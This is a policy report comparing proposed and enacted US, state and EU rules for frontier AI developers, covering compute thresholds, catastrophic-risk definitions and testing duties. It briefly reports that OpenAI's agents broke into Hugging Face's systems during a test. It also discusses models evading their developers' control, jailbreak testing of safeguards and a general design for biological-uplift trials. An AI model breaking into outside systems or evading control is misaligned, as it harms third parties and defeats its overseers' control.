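# What proposed AI laws would require of frontier developers: catastrophic-risk testing, publication and accountability to government

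## What is being proposed, and where each proposal stands

Frontier developers are the small group of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since 2024, the European Union, several US state legislatures, members of Congress and one of the developers have written rules that would require these companies to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency. Some of those rules are law. As of early December 2026, the US federal ones are still proposals, and the bills among them are about to expire.

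The American texts define catastrophic risk fairly consistently as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Typical cases are a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

Legislators single out a few companies because they expect such capabilities to appear first in the largest and most expensive models. They usually set the threshold by training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and often add a revenue or spending test. They also have a political reason to keep the group small. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the main House bill for reaching only a "handful of companies" and leaving startups alone (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen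 Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

How much each of these texts matters depends on its legal force. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment at will. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, had each published a safety framework (a developer's own document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks) before any American law required one. Nobody has to comply with a proposal, whether it is a bill, a draft bill or a published policy plan. A law in force carries penalties, but a legislature can enact a law months before it takes effect, as New York's did.

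### The federal proposals

One of the two most discussed proposals comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which the proposal would itself regulate. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published on 10 June 2026 and aimed mainly at the US federal government, recommends mandatory testing for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Developers would also publish their results and submit to outside evaluation, and government would gain some way to block or deter dangerous deployments. The framework is a policy plan and has no legal force.

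The other is the FRONTIER Act, which began as part of a much larger discussion draft. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in the first week of June 2026. Its first title covered frontier models, and the rest covered subjects including AI education, labor statistics, cybersecurity and research security. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) led with the most criticized clause, a three-year bar on certain state laws.

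On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors, two from each party, introduced an altered version of the frontier part as H.R. 9925. Its duties would increase with the developer's size, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no later action. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

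An older Senate bill goes further on one point, by requiring a government test of a finished model before its release. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The Department of Energy would run the testing program. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, both civil-liberties advocates and industry were likely to question that choice. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results.

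Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar first introduced in 2023. They had released no text by 10 September, when Semafor reported that AI laboratories and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report that draft versions would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms of their models. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* summarizes a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. The company reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. This evidence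 is secondhand and thin, but it would be consistent with Anthropic's published plan, which suggests, as one check on the agency, that it could act only by going to court.

The latest proposal is from Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. On 7 October 2026 she released six principles to guide legislation and executive action, set out in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). There is no bill text. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* lists federal safety standards, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits before a covered model's release. MeriTalk also noted that Cantwell could return as committee chair if Democrats won the Senate, which they have since done.

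### The laws already enacted

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, written by state senator Scott Wiener, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025. As amended the following spring, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed it with the California and New York laws as a state frontier-safety statute.

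The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models that the Act classes as having systemic risk. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, and companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with the binding Act.

| Text | Author | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties |
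|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Framework | Anthropic | Policy plan, 10 June 2026 | Testing, publication, outside evaluation, security; options for blocking models |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Transparency, incident reports, outside audits and assessments; three-year preemption |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Bill, 23 July 2026; no floor vote; Trahan is rewriting it | Tiered transparency, audits and assessments; emergency orders |
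| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal | Bill, September 2025; not enacted | Federal testing before release |
| Revision of a 2023 Senate bill | Sens. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Talks; no public text as of September 2026 | Reportedly, legal responsibility for mitigating harms |
| Six principles | Sen. Cantwell | Policy plan, 7 October 2026 | Federal standards, continuous testing, audits before release, incident reports |
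| SB 53 | California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework and model reports; incident reports |
| RAISE Act | New York | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Legislature passed it in May 2026 | Transparency and accountability for the largest models |
| AI Act | European Union | In force; model duties apply since August 2025 | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security |
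| Code of Practice | European Commission, with independent experts | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Detailed means of complying with the AI Act |

### From disclosure to the power to stop a model

Anthropic's position changed substantially in eleven months. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, which Anthropic published on 7 July 2025, proposed mainly disclosure. The largest developers would publish a safety framework, certify their own compliance with it, and issue a system card (a public document on one model's tests, results and safeguards) at each deployment. Lying about compliance would become an offense. The plan did not call for outside evaluators to check the developers' work or give any agency the power to block a model's release.

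The company proposed only disclosure because it thought agreed safety standards and evaluation methods were months to years away. It also thought rigid government standards would do harm, since evaluation methods go out of date within months. Disclosure, it argued, would at least give policymakers evidence on whether to regulate further. Requiring it would also prevent companies from withholding information they were then disclosing voluntarily as their models became more powerful.

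By June 2026 Anthropic wanted mandatory testing, independent evaluation, penalties that scale with global revenue, and legal authority for government to block or deter deployment. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* justifies these measures mostly by pointing to how quickly AI capabilities have grown. A few years earlier AI models could barely write code; in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic expects the trend to continue and the risk to grow with it. It adds that state laws, which it had supported, already require companies to publicly describe their safety practices, and that at this pace "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

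The estimate of danger changed much more between the two documents than the state of the science did. Anthropic concedes in the 2026 plan that evaluating frontier models is a young discipline and that a mature ecosystem of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It had argued against firm rules on similar grounds a year before. Someone persuaded by the 2025 argument could fairly ask why a power to block models should rest on tests of that quality. Anthropic responds by leaving the enforcement design open. It offers options for powers and limits on them, and suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter version and tighten it as evaluation improves. Anthropic also has a commercial stake, since it already publishes much of what the law would require, and new duties would probably cost it less than they would cost a rival that does not.

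IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September 2026 that the company was also lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another technology company, Hugging Face.

### Whether a federal law would displace the state laws

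Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been the hardest dispute to resolve. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 then set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". None of these efforts has produced a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

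The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law it had in mind. The sponsors argue that one national standard is easier to follow than fifty. Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes, and even then would limit preemption to the functions the federal law covers.

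On 19 November Trahan released an outline that reverses the clause. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the result as a floor, meaning that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text was still unreleased ten days later. It is also unclear who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", and that question could lead to a good deal of litigation. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said at a panel on 1 December that the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach". A floor would not guarantee one. At the same event Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, attacked the idea of a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

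### The position in early December 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her rewritten bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The bill could therefore lose its bipartisan sponsorship, which was its main political asset. Besides the new preemption clause, her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

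The president remains the larger obstacle. In September Trump dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". His administration has opposed even a Republican's state transparency bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told Utah's Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which then died. None of these statements is a formal veto threat against a particular federal bill, but they make a veto of a strong one plausible.

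A veto would be hard to override. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic side would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach but an override would be very hard without another shocking incident. He favors much stricter rules than Congress is considering, and he thinks hearings are more promising in the near term, as are provisions attached to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defense bill. Crowell & Moring are more guarded, noting bipartisan interest but saying that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

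Little has happened since mid-October that would bind a frontier developer. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permitting and the energy costs of data centers. House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds wrote to the White House asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. On 2 December Keith still described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

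The present two-year Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. H.R. 9925 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would each have to be reintroduced, given a new number and referred to committee again, and their sponsors could change the text. The state and European laws are unaffected, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

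## Which developers, models and risks are covered

Most of these texts apply to developers based on training compute and then on the developer's revenue or spending. The main duties cover only a defined group of risks, so they may not require anything of a very large developer for a danger outside that group.

### Thresholds by compute and money

Anthropic proposes covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. A developer must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold reflects Anthropic's current view of how much compute it takes to train a potentially dangerous model.

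The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and has three tiers of developer. Under the bill text published by Trahan's office, any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold is a frontier developer. It is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if, over the same period, they had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. According to Roll Call, the June discussion draft instead called a developer large if it had earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

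Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit, an outside check that they followed the framework. Only very large developers would need an adequacy assessment, in which a government-licensed body judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

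California, New York and Illinois now use the same two thresholds to classify developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, gives them as 10^26 FLOP for a frontier developer and, for a large frontier developer, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which its legislature passed in May, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, the same as New York's.

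New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally classed a developer as large if it had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the switch from compute spending to revenue narrows the group with the heavier duties. A well-funded laboratory with few customers no longer counts as large. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also exempts the Empire AI consortium, and it exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research.

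*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk class regardless of the developer's revenue.

| Text | Training compute | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
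| FRONTIER Act, frontier tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 FLOP | None for basic duties; over $500 million revenue in the last calendar year for the rest |
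| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same as California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same as California |
| AI Act (EU), systemic risk | Presumed over 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate other models | None |

### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers offer their models in Europe. Developer A trained a model with 4×10^25 FLOP and earns $700 million a year from AI. Developer B used 2×10^26 FLOP, and over the past 36 months it took in $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI development. Developer C used 5×10^26 FLOP, and over the same period it took in $20 billion and spent $30 billion. For simplicity, assume that all the money B and C took in and spent relates to AI and was spread evenly over the three years.

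| Developer | Anthropic's proposal | FRONTIER Act | California, New York, Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk |
| B | Not covered | Large | Frontier developer, but not large | Presumed systemic risk |
| C | Covered | Very large | Large | Presumed systemic risk |

A has a substantial business, but its model used less than half the compute at which the FRONTIER Act starts to apply. B averages $20 million a year in revenue and $500 million in spending, both under Anthropic's limits. But Anthropic's proposal would cover B too if $1.1 billion of its spending fell in the latest year, which could easily happen at a fast-growing laboratory.

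If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, leaving out B seems harder to defend than leaving out A, because B's model took five times as much compute. Anthropic's limits spare young companies the cost of compliance, but a company that spends half a billion dollars a year can probably afford some testing.

The FRONTIER Act also has a gap, because its upper tiers cover only developers that meet thresholds for both revenue and spending. Anthropic's proposal would cover a laboratory that spent $10 billion of investors' money on training and sold nothing, because spending alone is enough. The FRONTIER Act would leave that laboratory in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework or commission an audit, unless an affiliate had the revenue. A developer with $30 billion in spending and $4 billion in revenue would avoid the adequacy assessment. Revenue is a poor measure of danger in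 such cases, particularly when a company keeps its best model for internal use.

The state laws count a parent company's revenue, so a small AI laboratory owned by a large retail chain would become a large developer once it trained a frontier model. Anthropic's proposal would count only revenue from AI. The state laws also use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act recalculates revenue on the first day of every month.

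### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, and the FRONTIER Act's definition differs by only a few words. All four define it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size. The harm must come from a single incident and from one of several listed causes.

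None of the four defines "foreseeable" or "material", or gives a probability. A developer that puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten thousand cannot tell from the definition whether the risk counts. (Whether the risk is acceptable is a further question, and the FRONTIER Act answers it by weighing benefits against risks.)

"Materially contribute" is a fairly low standard, because the model need not be the main cause. If a terrorist releases a pathogen after a model has corrected his mistakes in growing it, the model has probably contributed materially even though a person made every decision. An earlier version of New York's bill set a higher standard. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which also had to be a "substantial factor", and the definition excluded harm that the developer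 could not reasonably have prevented. The amended act dropped these conditions when it adopted California's wording. The definition also covers storage and use, so it can include risks from stolen model weights or from a model that the developer runs only for its own staff.

Deaths and serious injuries count equally toward the threshold of more than 50 people. The alternative $1 billion threshold covers harm to property, including intangible property, but the FRONTIER Act and the RAISE Act exclude a fall in the value of equity. Under these acts, a cyberattack that did $200 million of damage and cut the victim's market value by $3 billion would not meet the $1 billion threshold.

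The single-incident requirement excludes more than any other. If AI agents working without supervision cheated 100,000 people out of $20,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, and theft by false pretense is one of the listed causes. A lawyer could argue that this was a single incident if one group ran the whole scheme through one system, but the argument would almost certainly fail if hundreds of unconnected criminals had used the same model, even though the victims would have lost just as much. None of the definitions explains where one incident ends and another begins.

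The state laws list three causes:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control.

The FRONTIER Act changes the first cause by replacing "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available" and by adding cyber weapons. Adding cyber weapons is the more important change. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step as it writes malware, then uses the malware to shut down a port, causing $2 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act would cover this case, but the state laws seem not to, even though the harm is large enough, because a human supervised the model throughout and cyber weapons are not on their list.

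A user might approve each step of an AI agent's attack by clicking a button without reading what the agent proposes. The state laws' coverage of such an attack would depend on whether this counts as "meaningful" human oversight, a phrase the laws do not define.

All four texts exclude three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form, provided the source is not another foundation model. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. The exclusion probably also does not apply when a model combines fragments from forty scientific papers into a working procedure, because the procedure may not be public even though every fragment is. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The third is harm from a model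 combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### The four enumerated risks, and what each list leaves out

Anthropic recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, but its proposed testing requirements cover four specific risks: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could amplify the other three. It chose these risks because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier models could plausibly enable it in the near term. It expects the list to change.

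| Danger | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's four risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes, if expert-level | Yes, if not publicly available | Yes |
| Help with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes, if expert-level | Yes, if not publicly available | No |
| Help for a human hacker who stays in charge | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack by an unsupervised model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
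| Extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Yes | Yes | Only through hacking or loss of control |
| Model evades control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research that speeds up other risks | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes |
| Harm spread over many small incidents | No | No | Probably not |

Automated AI research fits the legal definition badly because it causes no immediate injuries. But a model that does the work of a hundred AI researchers may produce a successor with dangerous abilities sooner than anyone has prepared for. By listing automated research separately, Anthropic would require developers to look for this danger before an incident that kills more than 50 people becomes foreseeable. The reason for omitting chemical and nuclear weapons is less obvious, since their harm could also be severe and irreversible. Anthropic presumably thinks models are less likely to make the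 decisive difference there, but it does not argue this in its proposal.

Anthropic's list also seems to conflict with its definition. The proposal describes the four items on its list as "catastrophic risks" in particular fields. If that term means exactly what it means in SB 53, it again excludes hacking under human direction, although the category "offensive cyber operations" plainly suggests that Anthropic wants such hacking tested. A legislature that adopted the proposal would need to amend the definition, as the FRONTIER Act does.

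The EU's definition of systemic risk is much wider. SpringLex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the definition, which covers foreseeable damage to people's health, safety, security or basic rights, or to society at large, if that damage can spread widely. It sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so the fraud by unconnected criminals could qualify. This breadth leaves providers less certain which risks count, because they have no number to measure a risk against. The American definitions are narrower partly because other laws already deal with ordinary fraud and injury, and the FRONTIER Act expressly leaves generally applicable state laws in place. Leaving those harms to other laws is reasonable if the laws can keep up with crimes that AI makes far more numerous.

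### How well training compute tracks danger

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, but nobody knows exactly what the model can do until someone tests it. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two, but verification is harder because outsiders usually depend on the developer's own figures.

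A compute threshold needs to count more than the initial training run, because developers now improve models afterward, often through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. The FRONTIER Act and the three state laws add this later compute to the total. A model with 7×10^25 FLOP of initial training and 4×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore totals 1.1×10^26 and crosses the threshold, though neither stage would do so alone. The EU also counts cumulative training compute. Anthropic's proposal refers only to "training FLOP" and would need a similar rule. None of these tests counts the compute a model uses when it answers, even if using more lets it solve a harder problem.

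Adding up compute across training stages raises the question of whose compute counts. A startup might download a model that another company trained with 3×10^26 FLOP and fine-tune it with a tiny fraction of that amount. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, which should exclude the startup. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The FRONTIER Act omits SB 53's phrase about the developer's own use, which leaves a little more room to dispute whether the startup is covered.

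Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, is a more serious problem for compute thresholds. If a developer distills a 5×10^26 FLOP model into a 5×10^24 FLOP model that can do most of the same things, the smaller model is twenty times below the American legal threshold. The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, as JD Supra noted, but the amended text has no such clause. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act mentions distilled models in its definition of a frontier model.

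Anthropic's proposal may do slightly better. It never precisely defines "covered model", but it describes models as covered when they are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. On that reading, a distilled model would count if it came from a covered developer, but not if it came from a small company, however capable the model was. Anthropic also wants developers to watch for and report unauthorized distillation of their models. This could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it would not make the company that copied the model subject to the rules.

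Some legislators have set thresholds in dollars instead of FLOP. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Democratic Rep. Ted Lieu of California and Republican Rep. Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced on 23 July 2026, covers systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more FLOP, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger training runs. Read literally, the revenue test would also exclude a new system during its first year on sale.

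The bill's focus on commercial systems also means it may not cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. It applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Coverage under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act starts with training, so those measures can apply to a model before anyone outside the company uses it.

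### Who could change the thresholds

Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, and that a dangerous capability takes 2×10^26 FLOP today. After two years it would take 5×10^25, which is half the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The compute needed would stay above Anthropic's threshold until the fifth year. Cheaper hardware, by contrast, lets more companies cross a fixed threshold, including some whose models are by then well behind the frontier.

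The FRONTIER Act allows for only one of these changes. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the official to set them so that they include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If those advances made smaller models dangerous, the official could not lower the thresholds to cover them, and Congress would have to pass another law. The restriction does assure startups that an agency will not suddenly extend the law to them, and it keeps the group of covered developers small, which some of the bill's supporters value.

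Anthropic proposes reviewing the threshold at least once a year, without limiting whether it can go up or down, and says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Such a threshold would track danger more closely, but somebody would have to test models below the compute line to find out which ones the law covers, and the smallest developers are the least likely to have done so. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The law leaves the response to future legislation, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology starting by 1 January 2027.

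The EU's rules are the most flexible. A model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to present systemic risk, but its provider can contest this by showing that it does not (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). The Commission must also amend the thresholds when algorithmic or hardware progress makes that necessary. These provisions would let it cover a distilled model that the American thresholds miss, provided it learned of the model's capabilities in time.

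## The duty to test for catastrophic risks

Most rules for frontier developers require someone to find out what the models can do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared US state bills with international approaches. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* lists risk assessment among four measures that recur across them.

Together, the American texts imply an assessment in five steps, though none sets it out as a procedure. The developer names a threat, measures the capability that the threat depends on, compares the result with a threshold, tests the safeguards, and estimates the residual risk (the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place).

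### A biological-weapons case, step by step

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon. "Misuse in biology" is too vague to test, so the developer has to describe a particular way the harm could happen. It might describe a person with some university biology and little laboratory experience who wants to grow and release a dangerous pathogen and consults the model for several months. The choice of person determines what to measure, because a trained virologist already knows most of what a chatbot could explain, while a novice may fail at routine work that experts never think to write down.

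The developer then measures how much the model would help that novice. Written questions cost little to run, so the developer can repeat them on every version of the model. Experts can also spend days trying to get useful answers out of it. The most direct method is an uplift trial, which measures how much more people can do with the model than without it. Researchers randomly assign novices to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone, and both groups attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones. All of these tests should use a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to give the answer.

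The developer should set the threshold for counting a model as dangerous before it sees the test results, since a company with a finished product will be tempted to pick a threshold that the product stays below. Suppose the threshold is that novices with the model complete the tasks at least twice as often as novices without it. If 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 24 of 100 succeed with it, the model is over the threshold and needs strong safeguards.

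A developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, add a second program that scans conversations, and close suspicious accounts. To test these safeguards, testers try to get past all of them, using tricks that circulate online (known as jailbreaks) and putting in about as much effort as a determined attacker would. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, good results offer little assurance, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing and run it without the scanner.

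A recent chemistry benchmark shows why a developer should measure capability and safeguards separately. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, built the benchmark with the Commerce Department's testing unit. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Even when a model identified a question as one that might have a harmful use, it still answered in most cases. A developer that checked only whether its model could identify dangerous questions would have overrated its safeguards.

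The last step combines these results into an estimate of residual risk. Suppose that 50 people a year would seriously attempt an attack, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and a 5 in 10,000 chance with a version that has no safeguards. That version would add 50 × 4/10,000 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years on average. Safeguards that prevent nine in ten of these people from getting the model's help would reduce that to one extra attack every 500 years.

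All of these inputs are invented, and a real developer would have to guess some of them too. If the safeguards stop only six people in ten, the estimate becomes one extra attack every 125 years. If 500 people a year would try instead of 50, it returns to one every 50 years even with the better safeguards. No test of the model can show how many people would try. The calculation also assumes that safeguards stop skilled and unskilled people equally often, when the people who get past them are probably those most likely to succeed at the remaining steps. Testing also cannot determine whether one attack in 500 years is acceptable.

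### Who runs the test

The American texts give the job to the developer, to the government, or to the government if the developer agrees.

| Text | Who tests | Dangers tested | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | The developer, with an outside evaluator giving its own view | The four enumerated risks | By general release, if the model is more capable or its safeguards weaker; overall assessment every six months |
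| FRONTIER Act | The developer, in the large and very large tiers | Catastrophic risk | Before release and before internal use |
| SB 53 | The developer, if large | Catastrophic risk | Before release and before extensive internal use |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | "Adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and weaponization | The developer must be taking part before release |
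| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Agreements with the Commerce Department | Its testing unit, if the developer agrees | Cyber, critical infrastructure, biological and chemical | Before release |

### Testing by the developer

Anthropic's proposal creates the most direct duty to test. Covered developers would have to test their models for each risk it lists, and an agency could seek civil penalties from developers that did not.

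The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 both rely on a safety framework that the developer writes itself. SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it applies mitigations based on the results. The developer must then comply with the framework. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording.

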